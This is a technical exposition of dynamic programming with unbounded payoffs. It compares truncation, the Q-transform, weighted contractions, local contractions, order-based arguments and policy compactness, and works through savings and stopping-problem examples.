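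Wang and Blanchet's main result is that the Lipschitz property returns when the decision maker evaluates each action by the worst next-state distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the nominal one. For non-negative payoffs with a drift condition, the resulting value function is locally Lipschitz for every $\varepsilon > 0$, even if $\delta L \ge 1$. If $\rho$ is the distance between the nominal distributions $Q(\cdot|s,a)$ and $Q(\cdot|t,a)$, then every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the first is within $\varepsilon+\rho$ of the second. Enlarging the radius from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\rho$ lowers the worst expectation by at most a multiple of $\rho/\varepsilon$, and $\rho \le L\,d(s,t)$. In the doubling example with $W_1$, this argument gives a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.71 + 2/\varepsilon$, or about 20.7 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The bound must grow without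 limit as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0 because the value function at $\varepsilon = 0$ is not Lipschitz.

Their theorem also covers payoffs that grow faster than linearly, such as $s^2$, which has no finite Lipschitz constant on the real line. For these they use a weighted Lipschitz condition, $|v(s)-v(t)| \le k\,(w(s)+w(t))\,d(s,t)$. If $w(s) = 1+|s|$, then $s^2$ satisfies this condition with $k = 1$, because $s^2-t^2 = (s+t)(s-t)$.

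### Hidden states

If the decision maker cannot see the state, the standard approach treats the current belief, a probability distribution over hidden states, as the state of a new decision process. Wasserstein distance is then a distance between states of the new process. Laschos and colleagues give a belief $\mu$ the weight $\int w\,d\mu$, where $w = 1+k\,d(s_0,\cdot)$. This weight equals 1 plus $k$ times the Wasserstein distance from $\mu$ to the belief that the state is certainly $s_0$, so it again grows linearly with distance.

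The drift condition carries over with the same constant because observations do not change the expected weight on average, as in the linear-Gaussian control problem with unknown parameters. Laschos and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists if action sets are compact, the growth and continuity conditions on payoffs and weights hold, hidden transitions are weakly continuous, and observation probabilities are continuous uniformly over events. Weak continuity of the observation probabilities would not be enough.

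Lipschitz bounds are also available for beliefs. In one of Demirci and colleagues' examples, the hidden state $x$ lies in $[0,2]$, the action $u$ lies in $[0,12]$, the cost is $x+u$, and the next state is uniform between 0 and $1+(x+u)/7$, capped at 2. Their formula gives a Lipschitz constant of $6/7$ in $W_1$ for the transitions between beliefs, whatever the decision maker observes. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) shows that the discounted value is Lipschitz in the belief if the discount factor times this constant is below 1. With $\delta = 0.9$ the product is 0.77. Since the cost has Lipschitz constant 1 in the hidden state, the optimal costs of two beliefs at Wasserstein distance 0.1 differ by at most 0.44.

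## What if payoffs have no lower bound?

The growth conditions so far bound the absolute value of payoffs by a multiple of a weight function. Many economic models violate the lower bound. If a person with wealth $s$ saves $a$ and consumes $s-a$, the standard payoffs $\ln(s-a)$ and $-1/(s-a)$ both fall to $-\infty$ as consumption approaches zero. The second is $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ with risk aversion $\gamma = 2$. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2021), in *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform*, call $\gamma > 1$ the empirically relevant range, and every payoff of this form in that range is unbounded below.

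### Why no weight function bounds these payoffs

The weighted contraction argument requires $|r(s,a)| \le Mw(s)$ for every available action. With the payoff $-1/(s-a)$ and wealth 1, saving 0.9 gives $-10$, saving 0.99 gives $-100$ and saving 0.999 gives $-1{,}000$. No finite $Mw(1)$ is large enough, and the same is true at any other wealth. A faster-growing $w$ doesn't help, because the payoff is unbounded across actions at a fixed state and $w$ depends only on the state.

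*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* nevertheless states that $w(k) = 1+|\ln k|$ suffices for a growth model with logarithmic utility. In that model a planner with capital $k$ and productivity $z$ produces $zk^\alpha$, chooses next period's capital $k'$ and receives $\ln(zk^\alpha - k')$. This weight fails both conditions of the survey's contraction theorem. At every $k$, the payoff falls without bound as $k'$ approaches $zk^\alpha$, so no multiple of $w(k)$ bounds it. The drift condition fails because the next weight $1+|\ln k'|$ grows without bound as $k'$ approaches zero.

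Even the optimal policy violates the drift condition. In the survey's simulation, $\alpha = 0.36$, $\delta = 0.96$, productivity $z$ is 0.9 or 1.1, and the optimal choice is $k' = 0.3456\,zk^\alpha$. From $k = 1$ with $z = 0.9$, capital falls to 0.311 and the weight rises from 1 to 2.17, but the drift condition allows the weight to grow by a factor of at most $1/0.96 \approx 1.04$.

The weight bounds the value function, which is a constant plus a multiple of $\ln k$ for each $z$, but the contraction proof needs more. It works if the planner may save only between 10 and 90 per cent of output and the weight is $100+|\ln k|$. Then $|\ln k'|$ and the absolute value of the payoff are both at most $0.36|\ln k| + 2.41$, so $\lambda = 1.024$ and the modulus is 0.983. The restriction doesn't change the solution here, because the optimal planner saves about 35 per cent, but one has to know this savings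 rate before solving the model.

### Truncating the payoff

A more general approach is to cap the losses, solve the capped problem, and then raise the cap. Suppose that $r(s,a) \le cw(s)$ for some $c \ge 0$, with no lower bound on $r$, and that the other conditions under which a weight function gave an optimal stationary policy still hold, including compact action sets and the drift condition. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that the value function then solves the Bellman equation and that a greedy policy for it is optimal. Their theorem also covers non-linear discounting, but the steps below are for a constant $\delta$.

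For $k = 1, 2, \dots$ let $r_k = \max(r,-k)$. A multiple of $w$ bounds $r_k$ from both sides, so the Bellman equation with payoff $r_k$ has a unique $w$-bounded solution $v_k$, which is the value function for that payoff. As $k$ grows, $r_k$ decreases to $r$, so $v_k$ also decreases. Since $r_k \ge r$, each $v_k$ is at least $v^*$. The functions $v_k$ therefore have a limit $v_\infty \ge v^*$, which may be $-\infty$ at some states.

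To see that $v_\infty$ solves the original equation, fix a state $s$ and write

$$h_k(a) = r_k(s,a) + \delta\int v_k\,dQ(\cdot|s,a), \qquad v_k(s) = \max_a h_k(a).$$

By monotone convergence, $h_k(a)$ falls to $h(a) = r(s,a) + \delta\int v_\infty\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$. It remains to show that the maximum of the limit equals the limit of the maxima, and this is where compactness enters. Let $a_k$ maximise $h_k$, and let a subsequence of the $a_k$ converge to $a^*$. For $k \ge m$,

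$$h_m(a_k) \ge h_k(a_k) = v_k(s) \ge v_\infty(s).$$

Since $h_m$ is upper semicontinuous, $h_m(a^*) \ge v_\infty(s)$. This holds for every $m$, so $h(a^*) \ge v_\infty(s)$. Conversely, $h(a) \le h_k(a) \le v_k(s)$ for every $a$ and $k$, so $h(a) \le v_\infty(s)$. So $v_\infty = Tv_\infty$, and $a^*$ attains the maximum.

Without compact action sets, the limit of $v_k$ can differ from the true value. In the earlier example, the decision maker picks a whole number $n$ and pays a bill of $\delta^{-n}$ after $n$ periods, which costs 1 in present value for every $n$. If bills are capped at $k$, the present cost is at most $k\delta^n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. So $v_k = 0$ at the start for every $k$, while the true value is $-1$.

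The upper bound on payoffs does its work in the last step. It gives $v_\infty \le cw/(1-\delta\lambda)$, and so, under a greedy policy $f$ for $v_\infty$,

$$v_\infty(s) \le E_f\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + (\delta\lambda)^n\,\frac{cw(s)}{1-\delta\lambda}.$$

The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, so $v_\infty \le v_f \le v^* \le v_\infty$. All of these are therefore equal, and $f$ is optimal. The stopping problem of Hordijk and Tijms has no such upper bound, and truncation does not help because its payoffs are never negative.

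Truncation does not give uniqueness. The argument controls large positive tails but not large negative ones, so the Bellman equation can also have solutions that are too low, such as the negative multiples of $1/\delta^x$ in the model with no payoffs. If a multiple of $w$ bounds another solution from above, the same expansion shows that a nearly greedy policy for that solution earns at least the solution's value, up to an arbitrarily small error. The value function is therefore the largest solution bounded above by a multiple of $w$.

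Value iteration also converges to $v^*$ if it starts from a large enough function. Let $U = cw/(1-\delta\lambda)$. Then $TU \le U$, so the iterates $T^nU$ decrease in $n$ and never fall below $v^*$. The compactness argument shows that their limit solves the Bellman equation, and the greedy-policy step shows that this limit is $v^*$. This proves convergence at each state but gives no rate.

### A saver without income

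Suppose that a person has no income, savings earn no return, the payoff is $-1/c$ and $\delta = 0.9$. Trying $v(s) = -A/s$ in the Bellman equation gives $\sqrt A = 1+\sqrt{0.9A}$, so

$$v(s) = -\frac{1}{(1-\sqrt{0.9})^2\,s} \approx -\frac{380}{s},$$

and the greedy policy consumes about 5.1 per cent of wealth each period. It earns exactly this value. No policy does better, because a policy with a finite value must have $\delta^tE[1/c_t] \to 0$, and wealth is never less than consumption, so $\delta^tE[v(s_t)]$ tends to zero too. If $-\infty$ is an admissible value, the constant $-\infty$ also solves the equation.

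In this example, the truncated values $v_k$ converge to $v^*$, but not uniformly. Capping losses at $k$ per period limits the total loss to $10k$, whereas $v^*$ falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the gap between $v_k$ and $v^*$ is unbounded for every $k$. At wealth 1, a cap of 100 raises the value from $-380$ to at least $-344$.

### Solving for the continuation value

The Q-transform avoids the unbounded function altogether. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below*, presented the method, and Ma and colleagues later extended it. Instead of $v$, the unknown is the discounted expected value after an action,

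$$g(s,a) = \delta\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s,a), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v(s) = \sup_a\{r(s,a)+g(s,a)\}.$$

The name comes from Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Q-learning includes the current payoff in that estimate. Here it is left out, since the current payoff is the part that can be arbitrarily bad. Putting the formula for $v$ into the definition of $g$ gives an equation in $g$ alone:

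$$g(s,a) = \delta\int \sup_{a'}\{r(s',a')+g(s',a')\}\,dQ(s'|s,a).$$

Let $Sg$ denote the right-hand side. Payoffs now appear only inside a supremum, so a ruinous action matters only if all the alternatives are ruinous too. Let $\bar r(s) = \sup_a r(s,a)$ be the best immediate payoff in state $s$. The method requires constants $B, L \ge 0$ such that $\bar r(s) \le B$ at every state and $\int\bar r\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) \ge -L$ for every state and action.

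If $|g| \le G$, these bounds give

$$-\delta(L+G) \le Sg \le \delta(B+G),$$

so $S$ maps bounded functions to bounded functions. Like $T$, it is monotone and discounts constants, so it is a contraction of modulus $\delta$ in the ordinary sup norm, with exactly one bounded fixed point $g^*$.

We still have to show that $v = \sup_a\{r+g^*\}$ is the value function. Ma and colleagues stress that this needs proof, because different functions $v$ can produce the same $g$. For example, changing $v$ at a state that no action ever leads to leaves $g$ as it was. The proof expands the equation under any policy $\pi$:

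$$v(s) \ge E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \delta^nE_\pi[g^*(s_n,a_n)].$$

The remainder is at most $\delta^n\|g^*\|$ in absolute value, so it tends to zero as $n \to \infty$ even though $v$ has no lower bound. Hence $v \ge v_\pi$. If a policy attains the supremum at every state, equality holds and the policy is optimal. Such a policy exists under the usual compactness and continuity conditions.

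Only one solution $v$ has a bounded $g$, since any such $g$ is a fixed point of $S$ and must equal $g^*$. The transform also gives a convergence rate for ordinary value iteration. Starting from zero, $T^{n+1}0 = \sup_a\{r + S^n0\}$, so the error of $T^{n+1}0$ is at most that of $S^n0$. The error of $S^n0$ is multiplied by at most $\delta$ each time $S$ is applied, uniformly over states, even though every iterate of $T$ is unbounded.

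### A saver with income 1 or 2

Now suppose the saver receives an income $y$ each period, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The payoff is still $-1/c$ and $\delta$ is still 0.9. The saver cannot borrow, so the amount saved $a$ lies between 0 and $s$, and next period's wealth is $Ra+y$ for some return $R \ge 0$.

Payoffs are negative, so $g \le 0$. For a lower bound, compare the best plan with one that saves nothing from the next period on. Whatever the person saved today, wealth tomorrow is at least tomorrow's income, so the plan consumes at least $y$ in every period. Its expected payoff per period is at least

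$$-\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12\right) = -0.75,$$

and discounting the stream from tomorrow gives $-0.75\,(0.9+0.81+\cdots) = -0.75\cdot 9 = -6.75$. Therefore

$$-6.75 \le g(s,a) \le 0, \qquad -\frac1s-6.75 \le v^*(s) \le -\frac1s.$$

The value function still falls to $-\infty$ as $s$ approaches zero, but the bounds determine it to within 6.75 everywhere. They hold however high the return is. Fast growth of wealth can make the value infinite only if payoffs are unbounded above.

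No tighter version of either bound holds in every case. For the lower bound, suppose $R = 0.4$. At wealth 2, saving a little lowers current utility by $1/2^2 = 0.25$ per unit saved and raises expected discounted future utility by only $0.9\cdot0.4\cdot\tfrac12(1+\tfrac14) = 0.225$, so it is best to save nothing. Then $g(s,0) = -6.75$ exactly, with $v^*(1) = -7.75$ and $v^*(2) = -7.25$. For the upper bound, suppose $R = 1$. A person who saves $a$ can live off the savings as in the previous example, so $g(s,a) \ge -342/a$, which tends to 0 as $a$ grows.

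When we iterate $S$ from zero, the initial error is at most 6.75 and each step shrinks it by a tenth, so the error is below 0.01 after 62 steps for every level of wealth and every amount saved.

### When the expected best payoff has no lower bound

Whether the Q-transform applies depends on the income process. If income is zero with positive probability, someone who saves nothing may have nothing to consume tomorrow, and $g(s,0) = -\infty$. The method can fail even when zero income has probability zero. If income is uniform on $(0,1)$, the expectation of $1/y$ is infinite, so the method fails for the payoff $-1/c$. It works for $-2/\sqrt c$, whose expectation when the person consumes all income is $-4$. For the saver without income, $g(s,a) = -342/a$, which also has no lower bound. Truncation covers all of these cases.

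The method also fails when losses come from the state. An example is the autoregressive model $s' = 0.8s+a+\xi$ with payoff $-s^2$. When $s$ is far from zero, tomorrow's best payoff is about $-0.64s^2$ whatever the action, so its expectation has no lower bound across states. An ordinary weight $K+s^2$ works here because every action has the same payoff at a given state.

Logarithmic utility is unbounded above as well as below. Ma and colleagues therefore measure $g$ against a weight $w$ that satisfies $\bar r \le Mw$ and the drift condition, and they keep the lower bound on the expectation of $\bar r$. For the saver with income 1 or 2 and $R = 1$, take $w = s+30$. Expected wealth rises by at most 1.5, so $\lambda = 1.05$ and the modulus is 0.945. Saving nothing gives $g \ge 9\cdot\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 3.12$.

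### A weight for the best payoff only

Ma and colleagues say that a suitable weight is generally hard to construct when payoffs are unbounded below. The difficulty is in bounding the payoff of every action, but the contraction argument does not require this, as in the linear-Gaussian control problem. If $|\bar r(s)| \le Mw(s)$ and the drift condition holds for every action, then $T$ maps $w$-bounded functions to $w$-bounded functions and is a contraction.

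Whenever the two bounds of the Q-transform hold, such a weight exists. Take $w = K+|\bar r|$, leaving out states where $\bar r = -\infty$, which the process never enters from elsewhere. Since $|\bar r| = 2\max(\bar r,0)-\bar r$, the expectation of $|\bar r|$ after any action is at most $2B+L$, and

$$\int w\,dQ(\cdot|s,a) \le K+2B+L \le \left(1+\frac{2B+L}{K}\right)w(s).$$

A large enough $K$ brings the modulus arbitrarily close to $\delta$. For the saver with income, $w = K+1/s$ and $\lambda = 1+0.75/K$, so $K = 75$ gives a modulus of 0.909. A weight on the best payoff also works for the model with payoff $-s^2$. This approach fails for a saver without income, because saving almost nothing leads to wealth near zero, where the weight would have to be arbitrarily large.

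| Method | Uniqueness | Value iteration | Example it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | no, but the value is the largest solution that a multiple of $w$ bounds from above | converges at each state from a high enough start, with no general rate | bills of $\delta^{-n}$ due after $n$ periods |
| Q-transform | among solutions with bounded $g$ | error shrinks by $\delta$ per step, uniformly over states | saver without income; payoff $-s^2$ |
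| Weight on the best payoff | among $w$-bounded solutions | weighted error shrinks by $\delta\lambda$ per step | saver without income |

All three methods yield an optimal stationary policy when actions are compact and the continuity conditions hold. Ma and colleagues credit Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2011) with showing that the value function solves the Bellman equation when payoffs are unbounded below, and list uniqueness as one of their own contributions. Their uniqueness result requires the lower bound on tomorrow's expected best payoff, a condition that fails for a saver without income.

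## Can existence be proved when no weight function gives a contraction?

A weight function works only if discounted payoffs shrink at a geometric rate. A problem can have a finite value and an optimal policy without that. Take the stopping problem of Hordijk and Tijms and divide its payoffs by $i$. In state $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the decision maker either stops and collects

$$\frac{1}{i}\left(1-\frac1i\right)\delta^{-i},$$

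or collects nothing and moves to state $i+1$. With $\delta = 0.5$, stopping in the first four states is worth 0, 0.5, 0.44 and 0.375 from the standpoint of state 1, and later stops are worth less. So it is best to wait one period in state 1 and to stop at once everywhere else.

No weight function covers this damped problem, because from state 1 stopping after $n$ periods is worth $2n/(n+1)^2$, which shrinks only like $2/n$.

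Existence can be proved in three other ways, using distances on parts of the state space, the ordering of functions, or the compactness of the set of policies.

### Distances on a growing family of sets

In 2003 Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero, in *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Bellman Equation*, replaced the single distance between functions by a sequence of distances. They cover the state space with compact sets $K_1 \subseteq K_2 \subseteq \dots$ and let $d_j(f,g)$ be the largest gap between $f$ and $g$ on $K_j$. An operator is a local contraction if, for some $\beta < 1$ and for $k = 0$ or $k = 1$,

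$$d_j(Tf,Tg) \le \beta\,d_{j+k}(f,g) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Their main theorem concerns deterministic problems with continuous payoffs and compact action sets that vary continuously with the state. If no action leads out of any $K_j$, the value function is the only continuous solution of the Bellman equation. Value iteration started from any continuous function converges to the value function uniformly on each $K_j$.

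Existence and uniqueness among continuous functions follow from the theory of bounded payoffs. A system that starts in $K_j$ never leaves it, so the problem restricted to $K_j$ has bounded payoffs and a unique bounded solution $v_j$. The restriction of $v_{j+1}$ to $K_j$ solves the same equation, so it equals $v_j$, and the $v_j$ together define one solution. Any continuous solution is bounded on each $K_j$, so it equals $v_j$ there.

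Suppose that capital $k$ produces $2\sqrt k$, which the owner divides between consumption and next period's capital. A stock of 4 produces exactly 4, and any larger stock must shrink. Capital that starts in one of the sets $K_j = [0,4j]$ therefore stays in it, so these sets meet the theorem's requirement. The set $[0,1]$ would not, because a stock of 1 can become 2. With the sets $K_j$, the theorem holds for every continuous payoff, however fast it grows.

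Weights can handle this case too. Let $w$ equal a constant $m_j$ on the states of $K_j$ outside $K_{j-1}$, with $m_j$ increasing and large enough to bound payoffs on $K_j$. The weight never rises from one period to the next, so $\lambda = 1$. The theorem adds uniqueness among all continuous functions, since one can choose the $m_j$ to also bound any two solutions.

If the system can move from $K_j$ into $K_{j+1}$, then $k = 1$ and the result is weaker. Choose $c > 1$ with $c\beta < 1$ and define

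$$d_c(f,g) = \sum_{j=1}^\infty c^{-j}d_j(f,g).$$

Then $d_c(Tf,Tg) \le \beta\sum_j c^{-j}d_{j+1}(f,g) \le c\beta\,d_c(f,g)$. This gives one solution within a class of functions that $T$ maps into itself and on which $d_c$ is finite. For a state that grows by 20 per cent a period with $\delta = 0.9$, take $K_j = [0,1.2^j]$. The contraction requires $c < 1/0.9 \approx 1.111$. A square-root payoff also requires $c > \sqrt{1.2} \approx 1.095$, so $c = 1.1$ works. A linear payoff requires $c > 1.2$, so no $c$ works. A weight function gives the same limits, and setting it to $c^j$ on the states of $K_j$ outside $K_{j-1}$ reproduces the argument.

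### An error in the proof and its repair

The paper's proof combined the distances $d_j$ into one,

$$d(f,g) = \sum_{j=1}^\infty 2^{-j}\frac{d_j(f,g)}{1+d_j(f,g)}.$$

Its Proposition 1(b) stated that a local contraction with $k = 0$ shrinks $d$ by a fixed factor on any class of functions with a common bound on each $K_j$. Matkowski and Nowak (2008) found a counterexample to this statement in *On Discounted Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Returns*, which also extended local contractions to stochastic problems.

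An operator that halves every function can still fail to be a contraction in $d$. Let $T$ be that operator, let $K_j = [0,j]$, and restrict $T$ to functions with $|f| \le j$ on every $K_j$. One such function is 0 up to $J-1$, rises to $J$ at the point $J$ and stays there. Its distance $d_j$ from zero is 0 for $j < J$ and $J$ for $j \ge J$. Halving the function multiplies its distance $d$ from zero by $(J+1)/(J+2)$, which is 0.917 for $J = 10$ and 0.990 for $J = 100$. This ratio approaches 1 as $J$ grows, so no contraction factor below 1 works for every $J$.

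Rincón-Zapatero and Rodríguez-Palmero (2009), in *Corrigendum to “Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Bellman Equation”*, repaired the proposition by replacing the 1 in each denominator with $m_j$, an upper bound on $d_j$ within the class. Each term is then multiplied by at most $2\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is $2/3$ when $\beta = 1/2$. The repair also requires a single $\beta < 1$ for all $j$, which holds in all their applications. The theorems still hold, and the proof by restriction to each $K_j$ does not use the faulty distance.

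### Unbounded shocks

With normally distributed noise, no compact set contains all possible next states. *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Stochastic Bellman Equation* (Rincón-Zapatero, 2019) therefore splits the state into a part that the decision maker chooses and a shock that evolves on its own. The distance between two functions is computed by taking a maximum over a compact set of values for the chosen part and an expectation over the shock.

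He also replaces the factor $\beta$ by an operator $L$ that acts on the whole family of distances, so that $d(Tf,Tg) \le L\,d(f,g)$. Let $r_0$ be the family of distances between a starting function $v_0$ and $Tv_0$. Suppose that $L$ is monotone and subadditive, meets a mild continuity condition, and satisfies

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^\infty L^t r_0 < \infty.$$

Then $T$ has exactly one fixed point within distance $R$ of $v_0$, and value iteration converges to it. Successive iterates differ by at most $L^tr_0$, and these bounds have a finite sum, so the iterates converge. Two fixed points within distance $R$ of $v_0$ differ by at most $2L^tR$ for every $t$. This bound is at most twice the tail of a convergent series, so it tends to zero and the two fixed points are equal.

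This theorem covers cases where no weight function gives a contraction, because it does not require the sum to converge geometrically. Suppose that state $i$ pays $\delta^{-i}/i^2$ and always leads to state $i+1$. No weight function gives a contraction, because discounted payoffs shrink only like $1/t^2$. Here $(Ld)(i) = \delta d(i+1)$, so starting from $v_0 = 0$ gives $(L^tr_0)(i) = \delta^{-i}/(i+t)^2$, which has a finite sum over $t$. The value at state 1 is $\pi^2/(6\delta)$, or 3.29 for $\delta = 0.5$.

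Averaging over shocks also relaxes the limit on growth. Suppose that savings are multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the payoff is the square root of consumption, and $\delta = 0.9$. A method based on the largest reachable wealth requires a discounted growth factor below 1, but here that factor is $0.9\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.10$. Taking expectations instead gives $0.9\cdot\tfrac12(\sqrt{1.5}+\sqrt{0.5}) \approx 0.87$, which is below 1.

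*Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Bellman Equation* (Rincón-Zapatero, 2023) reports a growth model with linear technology that admits no weight function but falls under this method. The method does not allow payoffs of $-\infty$, and the decision maker's actions must not affect the shocks. It also fails for the damped stopping problem, where $L^tr_0$ shrinks like $1/t$. The sum of these terms diverges because it includes the payoff from every stopping date, although the decision maker can collect only one.

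### Order in place of distance

For deterministic problems, Kamihigashi replaces distance by two functions $\underline v \le \overline v$ that satisfy the following conditions.

- $T\underline v \ge \underline v$ and $T\overline v \le \overline v$.
- The tail $\delta^n\underline v(s_n)$ has a non-negative lower limit along every path whose total payoff exceeds $-\infty$.
- The tail $\delta^n\overline v(s_n)$ has an upper limit of at most zero along every path.

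Then the Bellman equation has exactly one solution between $\underline v$ and $\overline v$. This solution is the value function, and value iteration from $\underline v$ converges to it at each state.

Because $T$ is monotone, the iterates from $\underline v$ increase and never exceed $\overline v$. Their limit solves the equation by the same exchange of suprema as for non-negative payoffs, so a solution exists. To prove uniqueness, let $v$ be any solution between $\underline v$ and $\overline v$. The tail of $v$ is at least that of $\underline v$, so the verification theorem gives $v \ge v^*$. Its tail is also at most that of $\overline v$, so following a nearly greedy policy gives $v \le v^*$.

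In the damped problem, $\underline v = 0$ and $\overline v(i) = \delta^{-i}/i$ meet these conditions. After $n$ periods without stopping, the discounted value of $\overline v$ is $\delta^{-i}/(i+n)$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. The equation also has the solutions $c\,\delta^{-i}$ for every $c \ge 1/4$, but each exceeds $\overline v$ for large $i$. In the Hordijk and Tijms problem, no $\overline v$ meets the conditions, because $T\overline v \le \overline v$ makes $\overline v$ at least as large as the stopping payoff, whose discounted value does not tend to zero if the decision maker never stops.

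The theorem identifies the value but does not provide an optimal policy, because without compactness there may be no action that attains the maximum. The direction of the iteration also matters, since starting from $\overline v$ can lead to a wrong limit, as value iteration from zero did in the example with bills of $\delta^{-n}$.

### Stability without a rate

Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, obtain optimal policies by placing conditions on one policy at a time. For a stationary policy $f$, let $T_f$ be the Bellman operator with the maximisation removed:

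$$(T_fv)(s) = r(s,f(s)) + \delta\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s,f(s)).$$

They call $T_f$ globally stable on a class of functions if it has exactly one fixed point $v_f$ there and its iterates converge to $v_f$ from every starting point in the class. The iterates need only converge at each state, at any speed. They state their theorem for costs. For payoffs, it requires that every $T_f$ be globally stable, that every function in the class have a greedy policy, and that some $b$ in the class satisfy $T_fb \le b$ for every $f$. The class must also contain the limit of every increasing sequence of its functions that is bounded above by a function in the class. Then an optimal stationary policy exists, and the value function is the only solution of the Bellman equation in the class.

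The proof starts from the value $v_f$ of any policy $f$. Since $Tv_f \ge v_f$, the iterates of $T$ from $v_f$ increase, and they stay below $b$, so they have a limit $\bar v$ with $T\bar v \ge \bar v$. Let $g$ be greedy for $\bar v$. Then $T_g\bar v \ge \bar v$, and applying $T_g$ repeatedly gives $v_g \ge \bar v$. But the iterates of $T_g$ from $v_f$ never exceed those of $T$ from $v_f$, so $v_g \le \bar v$. Hence $\bar v = v_g$ and $\bar v = T\bar v$. For any other policy $h$, $T_h\bar v \le \bar v$ implies $v_h \le \bar v$, so $g$ is optimal.

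One of their examples shows how much weaker this is than contraction. A state $k$ counts down to 0 without discounting. Continuing costs $2^{-k}$, and stopping costs 1 except at 0, where it is free. If we apply $T$ $n$ times to the constant functions 0 and 0.1, the results still differ by 0.1 at every state above $n$, so the sup distance never shrinks. But at each fixed state, the difference disappears after finitely many steps.

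Peng and colleagues apply the theorem only to bounded costs and list the unbounded case as an open problem. But the abstract theorem covers the damped problem if the class consists of all functions between 0 and $\delta^{-i}/i$. If the class included multiples of $\delta^{-i}$, the operator for the policy that never stops would have infinitely many fixed points.

Order arguments also help when the decision maker does not simply add up discounted payoffs. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, study the equation

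$$v(s) = \sup_a\left[(1-\delta)\,r(s,a)^p + \delta\,M(v)(s,a)^p\right]^{1/p}, \qquad p < 1,\ p \ne 0,$$

where $M(v)$ is an average of tomorrow's value, adjusted downwards for risk. This operator can push functions apart. With $p = 1/2$, $\delta = 0.9$ and a payoff of 1, raising $M(v)$ from 0.01 to 0.0121 raises the bracket from 0.0361 to 0.0396, an increase of 0.0035 from a change of 0.0021.

Monotone iteration still produces a solution. Uniqueness follows from the inequality $T(cv) \ge \psi(c)\,Tv$ for $0 < c < 1$, where $\psi$ is continuous and $c < \psi(c) < 1$. The inequality reflects the fact that multiplying future value by $c$ leaves today's payoff unchanged, so the total shrinks by a smaller proportion. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are two solutions with values between positive constants, and let $c$ be the largest number up to 1 with $u \ge cv$. If $c < 1$, then $u = Tu \ge T(cv) \ge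 \psi(c)\,Tv = \psi(c)v$, which contradicts the choice of $c$ because $\psi(c) > c$. So $u \ge v$, and by symmetry $u = v$. The argument requires payoffs between two positive constants, although the lower bound can be relaxed for $0 < p < 1$.

### Selecting the right solution by truncation

Bloise, Le Van and Vailakis (2024), in *An approximation approach to dynamic programming with unbounded returns*, deal with equations that have several solutions. In their main example a person with wealth $s$ consumes $x$, receives $\sqrt{x+1}-1$, and has $(s-x)/\delta$ next period. The value function is

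$$v^*(s) = \frac{\sqrt{1+(1-\delta)s}-1}{1-\delta},$$

but $\kappa s$ solves the equation for every $\kappa \ge 1/2$. The greedy policy for these solutions never consumes anything. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $s = 100$, the true value is 23.2 and the false solutions start at 50.

One way to prove existence is to cap payoffs at $n$, solve the capped problem, which has a unique bounded solution, and then raise $n$. With caps of 1, 2 and 3, the value at $s = 100$ is 10, 20 and 23.2, and higher caps do not change it. In general, if payoffs are non-negative and some finite $F$ satisfies $TF \le F$, the capped values increase to the smallest non-negative solution of the Bellman equation, which is the value function. If payoffs are non-positive, limiting losses to $n$ and raising $n$ gives the largest non-positive solution and an optimal policy, by the compactness argument for payoffs without a lower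 bound. Which solution the method selects matters most for recursive preferences like those of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, because an equation, rather than a sum, defines the value of a policy, and that equation may also have several solutions.

Capping gains finds the value but not always an optimal policy. In the Hordijk and Tijms problem with $\delta = 0.5$, starting from state 1 with gains capped at 1,000, the optimal policy is to stop in state 10. With a cap of a million, it is to stop in state 20, and with no cap there is no optimal policy.

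Bloise and colleagues add conditions meant to guarantee an optimal policy. At every state, the largest discounted expectation of $F$ after $n$ periods must tend to zero as $n$ grows. Both this expectation and the best payoff over $n$ periods must be upper semicontinuous in the state. These conditions work for the damped problem, with $F(i) = \delta^{-i}/i$, but they are not sufficient when transitions are random. The example with vanishing prizes satisfies them, because its states are isolated points and a multiple of its weight function serves as $F$, yet it has no optimal policy. The proof shows that the value function is upper semicontinuous in the state, but a maximum also requires the expected future value to be upper semicontinuous in the action. This holds if $F$ is also uniformly integrable under converging actions.

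### Compactness of the set of policies

The third approach proves that an optimal policy exists without solving the Bellman equation. Each policy, together with a distribution for the starting state, determines a probability distribution over entire histories of states and actions. If the set of these distributions is compact and the expected total payoff is upper semicontinuous on it, some policy attains the maximum, by the same argument that gives an optimal action in a one-period problem.

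In the Hordijk and Tijms problem the set of policies is compact, but the payoff is not upper semicontinuous. The policies "stop after $n$ periods" converge to "never stop", since they prescribe the same choices for longer and longer. From state 1 with $\delta = 0.5$, their values approach 2, while never stopping earns 0. A condition due to Manfred Schäl excludes this. Payoffs after date $n$ must become negligible uniformly over all policies:

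$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{p\ge n}\ \sup_\pi\left(E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=n}^{p}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)^+ = 0.$$

In the Hordijk and Tijms problem, a policy that stops after $m$ periods earns $2(1-\frac{1}{m+1})$. For every $n$ the supremum over $m \ge n$ is 2, so the limit as $n \to \infty$ is 2 and the condition fails. In the damped problem the supremum is $2n/(n+1)^2$, which tends to 0.

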